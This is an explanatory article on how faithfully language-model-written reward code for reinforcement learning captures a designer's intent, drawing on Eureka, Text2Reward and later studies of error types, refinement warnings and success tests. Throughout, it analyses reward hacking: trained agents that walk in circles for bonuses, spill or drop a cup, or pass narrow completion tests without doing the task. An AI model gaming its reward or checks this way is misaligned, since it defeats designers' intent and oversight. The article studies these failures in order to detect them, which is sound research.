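# Measuring how faithfully language models turn task instructions into reward code

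## What has to match what when an instruction becomes reward code?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a simulated kitchen or a video game. After each step it receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time. The reward function computes this number, and in simulators it is usually a short piece of code. Specialists have traditionally written it by hand. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of the researchers and practitioners polled reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the resulting rewards were sub-optimal.

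Large language models can now write reward code. A designer describes the task in a sentence or two, the model returns a program, and an agent trains on the rewards that program computes. If training goes well, the agent gets better at collecting rewards, but the code may not reward the behaviour the designer wanted. We need a few terms to describe this problem precisely.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which covers the training of language models, defines it as a function from each state of the environment to a probability distribution over actions, so the same vocabulary applies to robots and chatbots. A trajectory is the record of states and actions in one run. Its return is its total reward, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ at 0.9,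 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

An older way to control a robot is a finite state machine, a list of modes with hand-written rules for switching between them. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, note that such a machine fixes which behaviours are permissible but gives no formal way to compare them by cost or reward. A reward function supplies that comparison for every trajectory the agent could produce, including many that the reward's author never pictured. Training then pushes the agent toward whichever trajectories score highest.

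### A cup and four runs

In a constructed example, a designer gives a language model the instruction "carry the cup to the table without spilling". The model returns code that gives 10 points when the cup reaches the table and subtracts half a point per second, but has no term for spilling. Rewards are not discounted, and a run lasts at most 10 seconds.

| Trajectory | What happens | Sum | Return |
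|---|---|---|---|
| A | Careful walk, nothing spilled, arrives after 8 seconds | 10 − 4 | 6 |
| B | Fast walk, spills on the way, arrives after 4 seconds | 10 − 2 | 8 |
| C | Stands still for 10 seconds | 0 − 5 | −5 |
| D | Drops the cup after 2 seconds, which ends the run | 0 − 1 | −1 |

The code gives B a higher return than A, so an agent that trains on it successfully will learn to hurry and spill. Better training will make it do so more reliably. In D, dropping the cup ends the run and stops the loss of half a point per second, so an agent that has not yet found the table does better by letting go at once than by standing still. No line of the code rewards dropping the cup, but two reasonable-looking lines combine with the rule about when runs end to create that incentive.

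Adding a penalty for spilling fixes the reward if the penalty is large enough. For A and B, any penalty above 2 points ranks the careful run first. But a penalty of 2.5 fails if a spill saves six seconds instead of four, because six seconds are worth 3 points. Runs last at most 10 seconds, so a spill can't save more than 5 points' worth of time, and a penalty of 5 covers every case.

### Where a mismatch can enter

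A designer's intent becomes behaviour in four steps, any of which can fail even if the others succeed. The intent, which includes requirements that nobody would think to state, becomes an instruction. The instruction becomes reward code, training on the code produces a policy, and the policy produces behaviour when it runs in an environment.

An instruction can misstate the intent, even in published benchmarks. Ma and colleagues list the task descriptions they gave to the language model, most of them copied from the benchmarks' own documentation. The description for a task called DoorCloseInward is "require a closed door to be opened", but the benchmark counts a run as successful when the door handles end up less than 0.5 apart, which fits a door that is shut. DoorOpenInward has the opposite error. Its description is about closing an open door, but a run succeeds when the handles are far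 apart. A language model that followed either description faithfully would write a reward for the wrong task. Omission is presumably more common than reversal. If the designer of the cup task had left out "without spilling", the generated code would have matched the instruction perfectly but not the intent.

The code has to express the instruction in quantities that the simulator can compute. The review *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* calls the distance between the instruction and these quantities a grounding gap.

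The example in that review, posted in August 2026, is "keep the object stable". In code, this could mean little change in orientation, low contact force, little visible motion, or some mixture, so someone has to choose. Sometimes the simulator lacks the data needed to measure what the instruction asks for. The prompt that Ma and colleagues used forbids the language model to give the reward function any input that the environment's code does not already contain. If the kitchen simulator tracks the cup's position but not the liquid, the model cannot write a term that measures spilling directly, even if it understood the instruction.

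Training does not always find the policy with the highest return. Ma and colleagues point out that the same reward can perform very differently under the same learning algorithm when only the algorithm's settings change. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance in an agent's success into a part that comes from the language model writing different code each time and a part that comes from chance in training. On DoorKey-8×8, a grid puzzle in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, the standard deviation was 47.5 percentage points across reward programs and 0.3 across training runs. The code mattered less on simulated limbs and runners, where training chance and unexplained variation had the larger estimates. A bad result is therefore probably due to the code on the puzzle, but may have another cause on the runner.

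Training also changes which trajectories matter. Suppose the agent with the cup at first moves so slowly that it never spills. Its quicker early runs are better, so the penalty per second looks harmless. Higher return stops matching the intent only once the agent learns to move fast enough to spill. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* cites work on the general pattern, in which a reward tracks the intended objective closely under one policy but stops tracking it after strong optimisation. Checking a reward only on ordinary behaviour is therefore not enough.

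The behaviour of a finished policy still depends on the starting state and the environment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* writes the probability of a trajectory as the probability of the starting state multiplied by the probabilities of each action under the policy and each response from the environment. The same policy will produce different trajectories if the cup is filled to the brim or the floor is waxed, so ten clean runs with a half-full cup are weak evidence about how it will behave with a full one.

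### Faithful rewards that teach nothing, and the reverse

Faithfulness is the degree to which reward code favours the behaviour the designer intended over other behaviour. It does not measure whether an agent can learn from the code. For example, a reward could be 1 if the cup arrives full and 0 otherwise. A gets 1, and B, C and D get 0, so the reward seems faithful to the task. But such a reward, which researchers call sparse, can be hard to learn from. An agent that starts out moving at random may never deliver a full cup, and until it does, every run scores the same.

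Training on a sparse reward can produce much less success, even when the reward is the same test used to measure success. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on 12 tabletop tasks, once with the benchmark's own success test as the only reward and once with hand-written rewards that give credit along the way. The robots passed the test in 17% of runs with the test as reward and in 74% with the hand-written rewards.

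The standard remedy is reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards so that agents learn a task faster. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, agents on DoorKey-8×8 succeeded in 2.3% of runs with only the reward for reaching the goal, and in 97.6% with shaping code that a language model had written and then revised after short trial runs. Shaping can also produce a reward that is easy to learn from but doesn't match the task. On the same puzzle, one generated program gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to collect points by walking in circles, and reached the goal about 5% of the time.

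One form of shaping avoids this trap. The designer assigns every state a number Φ, called a potential, such as minus the distance from the cup to the table. Each move from a state s to a state s′ then earns a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a whole trajectory of T steps, the discounted bonuses cancel in pairs and leave only γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start). If the designer also sets Φ to zero wherever a run ends, the total is −Φ(start) for every trajectory from that starting point, so the bonuses cannot change how those trajectories rank. Without discounting, a step back from the table loses exactly the bonus earned by the step toward it, so walking in circles earns no net bonus.

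The shaping that language models write need not take this form, and Wang and colleagues state that their generated rewards carry no such guarantee. The theorem also doesn't help with choosing a good Φ. It preserves only the original reward's ranking, so B would still beat A if a perfect potential were added to the cup code above.

Changing a single number can improve one of these properties and worsen the other. With the spill penalty set at 20 points, every clean delivery ranks far above every spilled one, so the code ranks A against B better than before. But B's return falls to −12, below the −5 for standing still. An agent still too clumsy to carry a cup without spilling will learn not to try, and may never get the practice it needs. On these trajectories, any penalty above 13 has this effect, while a penalty of 5 does not.

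### The reward design problem

Researchers formalised this problem well before language models wrote code. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguished the reward an agent learns from and the fitness function that measures how well the agent did, which textbooks tend to merge. They defined the best reward as the one that leads a given agent to the highest expected fitness across the environments it might face. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis described the same distinction as one between the agent's goal, which is the reward, and the designer's goal. Choosing a reward that serves the designer's goal is then an optimisation problem in its own right.

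In 2009, Singh and colleagues found that the best reward can bear surprisingly little resemblance to the fitness function. They put an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness went up by one for each time step on which the agent was not hungry. Water earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best reward based on fitness alone included a penalty for being thirsty. The size of the penalty also mattered. The best value was 0.04, and rewards that made not being thirsty too attractive kept the agent at the water when it should have been eating.

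When generated code includes a reward term for something the designer never asked for, the term may be a mistake, or it may be what makes the task learnable. A reader can't always tell which from the code alone.

In the notation that later work uses, the reward design problem has four parts: a world model M, made up of states, actions and the rules by which one state leads to another; a space of possible reward functions; a learning algorithm A that takes a reward R and returns a policy A(R); and a fitness function F that scores each policy. The task is to find the R that maximises F(A(R)). Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) stress in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* that the designer can learn about F only by submitting policies and receiving scores. Ma and colleagues adapted the problem to language models by writing every part as code and adding an instruction as a text string.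 The language model reads the instruction and the environment's code and must output reward code R that maximises F(A(R)).

The instruction guides the language model but is not part of the quantity to be maximised, so the fitness function F determines the score when the two conflict. One *Eureka* task description tells the agent to pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but the task's fitness function checks only whether the kettle's spout is within 0.05 of the bucket. A policy that holds the spout there without pouring any water gets full marks.

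Lee and colleagues changed the formula for this reason. Their score takes both the policy and the instruction as inputs, so a humanoid told to push a package gently to its destination no longer scores well by throwing it there. Qian and colleagues also start from the observation that people often care how an agent does a task as well as whether it finishes. The change shifts the difficulty to computing the score, and neither the old formula nor the new one includes the intent, parts of which the instruction leaves unsaid.

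F(A(R)) also combines faithfulness and ease of learning in one number. A low score alone would not show whether a reward is unfaithful, like the one for walking in circles, or hard to learn from, like the sparse cup reward.

### Eureka's search loop

Ma and colleagues built Eureka to solve this problem by search, and much of the later work on generated rewards extends it or uses it as a baseline. Eureka gives the language model, GPT-4 in the original experiments, the instruction, general advice on writing rewards, and the parts of the environment's source code that define its states and actions, but leaves out any existing reward code. The model writes 16 candidate reward functions. Some crash, but at least one of the first 16 ran in every environment tested.

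Each working candidate then trains its own policy in a fast simulator, and F scores that policy. For most of the 29 tasks, F is a yes-or-no test of task success. The language model receives the highest-scoring candidate and a text summary, called reward reflection, that lists the values of each reward term and of F at several points during training. It uses these to write 16 new candidates. A search consists of five independent runs of five rounds each, so it can use up to 400 reward programs per task, and it outputs the program with the highest score. On most tasks, that program scored higher on F than the rewards human experts had written.

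When Ma and colleagues replaced the reflection summary with only the values of F, the average score on the nine tasks from the simulator's own collection fell by 28.6%. Their prompt for using the summary instructs the model to rewrite everything if success stays near zero, to rescale any term that is much larger than the others, and to rescale, rewrite or discard any term that hardly changes during training.

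This is sensible advice for making a reward easier to learn from, but none of it concerns faithfulness. The last rule could even do harm. If the agent never spilled during training, a spill penalty in the cup task would stay near zero, and under the prompt's rule it would be a candidate for removal. F is the only part of the loop that could reveal the problem, and only if whoever wrote it thought to measure the coffee. Ma and colleagues concede that their fitness function "may not fully align with human intent", and that many open-ended tasks may not have one.

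Researchers can measure the faithfulness of a generated reward at several points between intent and behaviour. Before training, they can run the code, read it or test it on chosen cases. After training, they can measure how often the agent passes a fixed test. Watching the agent, in person or by giving video to a vision-language model, can catch a spill that the test ignores. Researchers can also ask people to rank trajectories, such as A to D, and compare that ranking with the ranking by return, or compare the generated reward with one an expert wrote for the same task. When the agent is itself a language model, the reward often comes from a checker that accepts or rejects its answers, and the checker also needs testing. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* grades the resulting evidence in five levels: the code has the right format, it runs, it represents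 the task, it still produces the right behaviour after training, and it has some structural guarantee. The first two levels require only the code and a simulator. Showing that the code represents the task requires a reference independent of the code, such as an expert reward, a fitness function or a set of labelled examples.

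## Which mistakes appear in generated reward code, and can they be found in the code itself?

The easiest way to check reward code is to run it. The system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) uses basic unit tests to check that each candidate function executes and returns output of the right shape and type. If a function fails, the language model gets the failure as feedback and tries to fix it. Wang and colleagues run each function on dummy inputs in a sandbox that allows only simple operations such as `min` and `abs`, and give the model up to three more attempts after an error.

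### What running the code catches

*Text2Reward* (2023) reports a manual review of 200 generated reward functions for ten simulated manipulation tasks. The language model wrote half of them from the instruction alone and half with examples in its prompt, and was shown no error messages. About 10% of the functions contained errors, of four types: misused attributes of the simulator's objects, attributes that do not exist, syntax or array-shape errors, and calls to the wrong software package. Syntax and shape errors made up 30% of the errors. In the rest, the model picked the wrong item from the simulator's interface.

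All four types are mismatches between the code and the software it has to work with, so the 10% figure is no evidence that the other 90% of functions reward the right behaviour. The word "semantic" can also mislead. *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (2025), which concerns rewards for vehicles driving in platoons, sorts errors into semantic, syntax and runtime errors, but its semantic errors are mostly undefined or nonexistent variables. Having the model analyse the environment's code before writing a reward removed many of them. The few remaining syntax errors were mainly missing closing brackets.

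Giving the model less freedom also reduces crashes. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) compares four systems and finds the lowest error rate in Language to Rewards, where the model only sets coefficients for ready-made reward terms, and the highest in Text2Reward, where the model writes the whole function. But a model that only sets coefficients can still make one too large or too small.

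Code from newer models crashes less often when the prompt fully documents the interface. In a later experiment by Wang and colleagues, the prompt listed every available field and the meaning of every action number. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 together produced 156 functions, none of which were rejected. DeepSeek V4 Pro had 80 attempts accepted and 29 rejected. Of the rejections, 14 were answers from which the system could not extract a function, and 11 were for forbidden imports. Only one involved an undefined variable.

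An execution test checks whether a function returns a usable number. The cup code passes even though it ignores spilling, and code that rewarded the agent for spilling would pass too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of automated reward-design methods, gives an example from one round of Eureka's search on a simulated button-pressing task, in which the language model wrote eight reward functions and all eight passed verification. After a million training steps with each function, the best agent succeeded in 89% of runs and the worst in none. According to the same benchmark, checks for coding errors are particularly useful with weaker models, so they will probably catch fewer errors as models improve.

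### Five kinds of mistake

The mistakes that an execution test doesn't catch fall into five main kinds. In the made-up fragments below, `r` is the reward for the current step.

**A missing term.** This is the cup code from the previous section, written for a simulator that updates every `dt` seconds:

```python
r = -0.5 * dt
if cup_on_table:
    r += 10
```

Both terms are correct, but the code is mistaken because it has no term for spilling. *Auto MC-Reward* (2023) describes a real case from the video game Minecraft, where the first generated reward omitted the risk of the agent burning to death in lava.

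**A wrong sign or weight.** A single character can turn a penalty into a payment:

```python
r += 5 * spilled    # should be r -= 5 * spilled
```

A wrong weight is harder to notice. A penalty of 1 point for spilling looks reasonable, but the fast, messy run still scores higher than the careful one.

**A misread variable or interface.** In MiniGrid, the family of grid puzzles that includes DoorKey-8×8, the agent chooses among numbered actions. A model that guesses the numbering could write:

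```python
if action == 1:     # intended as "move forward"
    r += 0.1
```

Action 1 is actually "turn right", so this code rewards the agent for spinning on the spot. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* gives other examples that run without errors, such as code that gets the direction of an axis wrong or treats the agent's local view as the state of the whole environment.

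**A bonus paid at every step.** Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. The program that taught an agent to walk in circles on DoorKey-8×8 had, in effect, this rule:

```python
if action == 2:     # this really is "move forward"
    r += 0.02
```

Here the model understood the interface correctly. The problem is how much the bonus adds up to over a run.

**A bonus too weak to matter.** A reward of 0.001 for picking up a key points the agent in the right direction, but it may be too small to affect learning:

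```python
if just_picked_up_key:
    r += 0.001
```

Wang and colleagues rarely found this, and had trouble telling it apart from a failure of the learning algorithm. A weak bonus mainly makes a task harder to learn, but a weak penalty, like the 1-point penalty for spilling, changes which behaviour earns the most reward.

### Why a repeated bonus can pay for delay

Suppose reaching the goal of a puzzle earns 1 point and ends the run, the quickest solution takes 20 forward moves, and a run can last at most 200 steps. With a bonus of 0.02 per forward move, the quickest solution earns 1 + 20 × 0.02 = 1.4 points. An agent that keeps choosing "forward" until time runs out, even when a wall blocks it, earns 200 × 0.02 = 4 points. The highest-scoring run delays reaching the goal until the last step and earns 5 points.

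Discounting reduces the incentive to wait but may not remove it. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Wang and colleagues used on the grid puzzles, postponing the goal by one step reduces its value by about 1%, or 0.01 points. The extra step adds a bonus of 0.02, so waiting still increases the total reward. If the bonus were half as large, the gain and the loss would roughly cancel.

Suppose we replace the repeated bonus with two one-time bonuses, 0.2 for first picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door. Every solution requires both actions, so ignoring discounts, every successful run earns 1.45 points whether it takes 20 steps or 200. A failed run earns at most 0.45, but it still scores higher if the agent picks up the key, so the agent can learn from partial progress.

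One-time bonuses only roughly preserve the goal. Discounting makes earlier bonuses worth slightly more, and a bonus for something the solution doesn't need rewards the agent for taking a detour. Wang and colleagues describe one-time bonuses as an approximation to potential-based shaping, with a potential that counts the milestones reached so far but no correction for discounting.

The difference between the two kinds of bonus can come down to one missing flag:

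```python
if carrying_key:
    r += 0.2                      # paid at every step

if carrying_key and not memory["had_key"]:
    r += 0.2                      # paid once
    memory["had_key"] = True
```

The second version works only if the reward function can remember earlier steps. Wang and colleagues provide a memory that resets after each run. Without one, the function can't set a flag and would need another way to tell that the key has just been picked up, such as a record of events.

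### Diagnosing mistakes from a short training run

Wang and colleagues tested whether a few simple rules could identify these mistakes and help a language model fix them. In the main experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote rewards for nine MiniGrid puzzles and four continuous tasks: two in which a robot arm reaches for a target, one with a simulated runner and one with a one-legged hopper. All the agents learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and most results are averages over ten random seeds.

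The procedure starts with a short trial of 500 runs for a puzzle or 200 for a continuous task. If the agent succeeds in at least 95% of them, refinement stops. Otherwise, the language model receives its previous code, the success rate, the mean reward and any warnings, and writes a new version. After at most three revisions, a new agent trains on the final code for the full period (3,000 runs for the puzzles).

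Two rules generate most of the warnings. A mean reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 0.2 triggers a warning of "reward hacking", meaning that the agent is collecting rewards without solving the task. The forward bonus of 0.02 can push the mean reward past 0.5 after 25 moves. If both the mean reward and the success rate are below 0.1, the warning is that shaping is too weak. Another rule detects agents that stop improving, but it requires more than 1,000 trial runs, so it never applies in a trial of 500.

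The table gives the average success rates on five of the puzzles. "One attempt" means that the model wrote the reward once, without feedback.

| Puzzle | No shaping | One attempt | After refinement | Human-written shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
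| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Refinement helped a lot on the first two puzzles, though the KeyCorridor results varied widely between repetitions. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did better without generated reward shaping.

In one DoorKey-8×8 repetition, the first program gave one-time bonuses for the key and the door, but also 0.01 points for every step spent holding the key, and agents succeeded in 29% of the trial runs. The first revision removed the repeated bonus and rewarded progress across the grid, which raised success to 67%, and a second revision raised it to 78%. The final program used progress only to decide when to penalise an agent for being stuck, and the fully trained agent succeeded in 99% of runs.

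Wang and colleagues also sorted faulty programs by hand. Misunderstood interfaces were the most common problem on the puzzles, and reward flooding was the most common on the continuous tasks. A language model that labelled the same programs matched the researchers' labels on 32 of the 34 programs it assigned to one of these two categories, but on only 71.4% of the whole set. This agreement shows that the researchers' categories can be applied consistently, but it doesn't test whether they are the right categories.

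No warning rule covers the most common mistake on the puzzles, which is misreading an action number. This mistake might produce a high reward, a low reward or neither, and it cannot be distinguished from other causes using the training numbers. However, the refinement prompt includes a fixed list of common mistakes, which warns against bonuses at every step, confusion over action numbers and bonuses that are too small.

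Two control experiments suggest that much of the improvement comes from this list. In the first, the model received only the success rate and mean reward, without the list or the warnings. Success fell from 97.6% to 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and from 86.7% to 11.5% on KeyCorridor. In the second, the model also received the fixed list, but no warnings about its particular program, and success rose to 87.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 70.7% on KeyCorridor. The remaining gaps were too uncertain to show that the warnings helped.

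Moreover, in the main experiment, the model that wrote the reward only once had never seen the list. Wang and colleagues later gave both conditions the same detailed prompt and the same first program, and repeated the comparison with three language models on two puzzles. None of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With Haiku on KeyCorridor, the average fell from 52.1% to 46.5%. Opus 5's average rose from 84.2% to 99.9% on the same puzzle, but only four of its ten repetitions improved and the other six were ties. A model that knows the common mistakes in advance may avoid most of the ones the diagnosis would have found, though ten repetitions per comparison are too few to rule out that the diagnosis still helps.

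The rules also raise false alarms. The runner and the hopper have no yes-or-no test of success, so the system recorded a success rate of zero even though their mean reward was around 2,000. This triggered the reward-hacking warning in every round, and the language model responded by removing reward terms that had been working. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that compares returns in the first and second halves of the trial, which stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve performance. The original rule could also misfire on the KeyCorridor puzzle, where switching it off raised success from 71% to 100% in a small test with three repetitions.

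All of these repairs are meant to improve task success, and they are also judged by it. If the success test ignored spilling, an agent that spilled on every run would not trigger a reward-hacking warning, and refinement would stop once success passed 95%.

### Reading the code with a checklist

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight sanity checks that do not depend on the learning algorithm. The paper applies them to human-written rewards for self-driving cars, but they work equally well on generated code. The last column of the table gives an assessment of what each check requires.

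| Check | What would fail it | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to behave, with no guarantee that they leave the goal intact | The code and a separate statement of the goal |
| Order of preference | The reward prefers a run that people agree is worse | Two runs, real or imagined |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would | Three runs and an acceptable level of risk |
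| Learnable loophole | The reward encourages a bad habit seen in trained agents | Trained agents |
| Missing attribute | An outcome that matters has no term | A list of outcomes that matter |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | The code |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward to make agents perform better | The history of the design |
| Incomplete description | Nobody has recorded the discount, the time step or the rule for ending a run | The full specification of the task |

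A reward that fails any of the first four checks is flawed. Knox and colleagues treat failing any of the other four as a warning that calls for a closer look.

Only redundancy can be checked from the code alone, and even that takes some knowledge of what the variables mean. The final check matters because the incentive to drop the cup depended on the rule for ending a run. That rule is part of the environment, so even someone who understood the reward code perfectly would have missed the incentive.

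The preference check takes only a little arithmetic. Knox and colleagues imagined one car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and another that never leaves its parking space. They could estimate the returns of both under nine published reward functions, and seven gave the crash a higher return. Experts wrote all nine, and some appeared at leading conferences, so human authorship doesn't reliably show that a reward function is sound.

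A reward can pass this check and still score driving above staying parked for a car that crashes far too often. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a successful drive earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. The reward correctly ranks staying parked above crashing, but a car that crashes on one trip in ten still averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, more than it would get by staying parked. Driving remains the better choice until the car crashes on one trip in six. Knox and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for the nine published rewards and found that even the strictest gave a better score for driving than for staying parked to a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

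Knox and colleagues' check on shaping is harder to apply to generated code. They recommend measuring outcomes in the true reward and keeping any hints about how to behave in a separate function. They were confident that 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed used shaping, and none of the eight they examined in detail described that separation. Generated rewards have the same problem when they add a bonus for moving forward to a reward for arriving.

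Knox and colleagues warn against designing rewards by trial and error because the result may suit only the algorithm and training time used to tune it. They accept trial and error for a separate shaping function, and when watching an agent changes the designer's understanding of the task. The warning applies to every reward from a search like Eureka's, since the search revises code according to how well agents learn from it. This is a reason to test the final code under other conditions, but it does not by itself show that the code is wrong.

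### How well people and models review reward code

There is little direct evidence on how well people spot these mistakes by reading the code. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between reward functions for a grid world with food and water that Singh and colleagues used in 2009. Sometimes the practitioners saw only the functions, and sometimes they also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a score from −1 to 1 for how well a reward's ranking of behaviour agrees with a person's. Their rate of choosing rewards that trained capable agents rose by 41% when they saw the score. So even in a tiny world with two needs, specialists who could read the whole reward function benefited from knowing how it ranked behaviour. However, the study was small and did not ask them to find coding mistakes.

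Language models can find some errors when they have a specific requirement to check. *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement* (2024) reports a test with the sign of a collision penalty deliberately flipped. A "reward critic", a language model that judges each component against its requirement, found the mistake. A Eureka-style reviser changed only the weights, even after a prompt told it that the code contained errors. The test covers only one planted mistake, which was easier to catch because a positive collision term clearly contradicts a requirement to avoid collisions.

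The tendency to adjust weights also appears in ordinary use. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports diminishing returns from further rounds of revision, probably because most generated rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mainly tune the coefficients, which cannot add a missing term.

Some mistakes are easier to find by running the code on chosen examples than by reading it. CARD, a system covered by that benchmark, keeps successful and failed runs from earlier rounds and checks whether each new reward scores the successes higher. If not, it skips the compute-intensive training. This automates the preference check, but it depends on someone labelling the runs correctly. For example, if runs with spills are labelled as successes, a reward that leaves out spilling will pass.

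*Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* suggests a more targeted test: changing one relevant fact and nothing else. For the cup, a tester could take the record of a clean run, increase only the amount spilled, and recompute the return, which should fall. If the return stays the same, the code has no working term for spilling, either because the model left it out or because the term reads the wrong variable. If the return rises, the sign is wrong. The size of the change also shows whether the penalty outweighs the benefit of any time a spill could save. The test requires no training, but the simulator must record spills and the tester must think to check for them.

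*Auto MC-Reward* instead found its missing lava term by examining the agent's failed runs. A language model looked at the last moments of those runs, inferred why they had failed and passed the reason to the model that wrote the reward. A reviewer reading the first version of the code would have found no faulty line about lava, because the term was missing.

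## What does a high success rate show?

The most common way to judge generated reward code is to train an agent on it, run the trained policy many times, and apply a fixed test of task completion to each run. The success rate is the share of runs that pass. The test doesn't depend on the generated code, so the code can't raise the success rate just by assigning larger rewards.

### How Eureka and Text2Reward measure success

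Ma and colleagues evaluated Eureka on 29 tasks. Twenty of them involve a pair of simulated robot hands, and all but one of those 20 have a yes-or-no test. In the scissors task, for example, a run succeeds when the joint has opened past a set position. The exception, a task with two blocks to push, gives half credit if only the left block reaches its target and nothing if only the right one does.

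After a search has chosen a reward program, Ma and colleagues train five new policies on it with PPO. They test each policy at ten evenly spaced checkpoints during training, then average the highest score from each policy. If the best checkpoints of the five runs succeed 90%, 80%, 85%, 95% and 70% of the time, the reported success rate is 84%, even if all five policies had got worse by the end of training.

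*Text2Reward*, also from 2023, reports success rates for 17 simulated manipulation tasks, using reward code written by GPT-4. On 13 of them, agents trained on the generated code did about as well as or better than agents trained on the benchmarks' expert rewards, in both success rate and learning speed. The researchers had tuned the learning algorithm to suit the expert rewards, so any bias in the comparison probably favoured the expert rewards.

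Their six locomotion tasks had no expert reward, so the researchers watched 100 runs of each and agreed on which ones counted as successes. Success rates ranged from 94%, for a four-legged robot moving forward, to 100%, for a one-legged hopper doing a backflip. The 95% confidence interval for 94 successes in 100 runs is about 88% to 97%. That interval covers only chance variation between runs of one agent, and a second agent trained on the same code could do much better or worse.

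### What the measure does well

Once written, a completion test takes almost no effort to apply and always gives the same result for the same run. With up to 400 programs per task, Eureka's searches could train as many as 11,600 policies, far more than anyone could watch.

Success rates also reveal rewards that don't train useful behavior, such as the button-pressing reward that passed its code checks but never led to a success, or the bonus that trained an agent to walk in circles.

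On simple tasks, completion tests agree fairly well with human judgment. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched clips of trained agents and rated how fully each had done its task. On Meta-World, a set of tabletop tasks for a robot arm, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's measure of success. The correlation was only 0.36 on a set of assistive-robot tasks and 0.26 on a set of humanoid tasks, both of which use more complicated scores.

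When the test covers everything the designer wants, a high success rate is close to conclusive evidence that the reward code is faithful. Grid puzzles are probably like this, because few people care what route the agent takes to the goal. Most problems arise in tasks where the designer wants more than the test checks.

### A human-written reward inside the search

Ma and colleagues wanted a system to automate trial and error in reward design "without human supervision", but their published algorithm requires the fitness function F as an input, along with the task description and the environment's code.

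F is itself a reward function. The "Sparse" baseline in the Eureka experiments trains agents directly on the benchmark's own rewards, which Ma and colleagues state are identical to the fitness functions. So every task in the evaluation already had a human-written reward, and the search used it throughout.

This criticism is less serious than it may sound, because writing F takes far less skill than writing a reward from which an agent can learn. For the task of opening a cabinet, F is one line of code that checks whether the door has moved past a threshold. Training on bare success tests like this gives poor results, which shows that a useful reward is harder to write. Eureka automates that harder job, but not the decision about what counts as success, and Ma and colleagues concede that F may not measure success correctly.

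Most later systems also depend on the benchmark's score. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* covers 12 methods that revise rewards using feedback from trained agents. In its implementations, nine of the 12 methods receive this score during the search.

### What a completion test leaves out

For the cup task, the obvious test is whether the cup reaches the table within 10 seconds. Trajectories A and B pass, although B spills, while C and D fail. Suppose one policy walks carefully in 90 of 100 runs and drops the cup in the other 10, and another hurries and spills every time. The policy that always spills gets the better score, with a success rate of 100% compared with 90%. If the test also required a full cup, its rate would fall to 0%, while the careful policy's would stay at 90%.

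That requirement is easy to add, but a designer who forgets to mention spilling in the instruction is likely to forget it in the test too, so the test won't reveal the error in the reward.

Sometimes the test is narrower than the instruction. According to its description, Eureka's bottle-cap task requires two hands to cooperate so that the cap does not fall. The test checks only that a distance, presumably the one between cap and bottle, exceeds 0.03, so a cap on the floor would pass.

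In other cases the instruction doesn't specify how to do the task. *Text2Reward* gives the example of a robot told to open a cabinet. The robot can open it by pulling the handle or the edge of the door, but pulling the edge is more likely to damage the furniture and the robot. The same problem affected one of the system's locomotion tasks, in which a four-legged robot had to lie down. The researchers counted 98% of its runs as successes, but the robot's orientation, which the instruction hadn't specified, was not the one a user wanted.

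Tests based on movement have a similar gap. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) describes how a four-legged robot told to trot could earn a high reward for forward motion while dragging its hind legs, much as the humanoid mentioned earlier could deliver a package by throwing it.

A success rate also depends on when success is checked. On Meta-World, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* counts a run as successful if the benchmark's success flag is on during at least one of its 500 steps, so an arm that puts an object on its target and then knocks it off still succeeds. For the assistive tasks, the paper defines a stricter measure, the fraction of steps on which the tool is at its target and the contact force meets a set condition.

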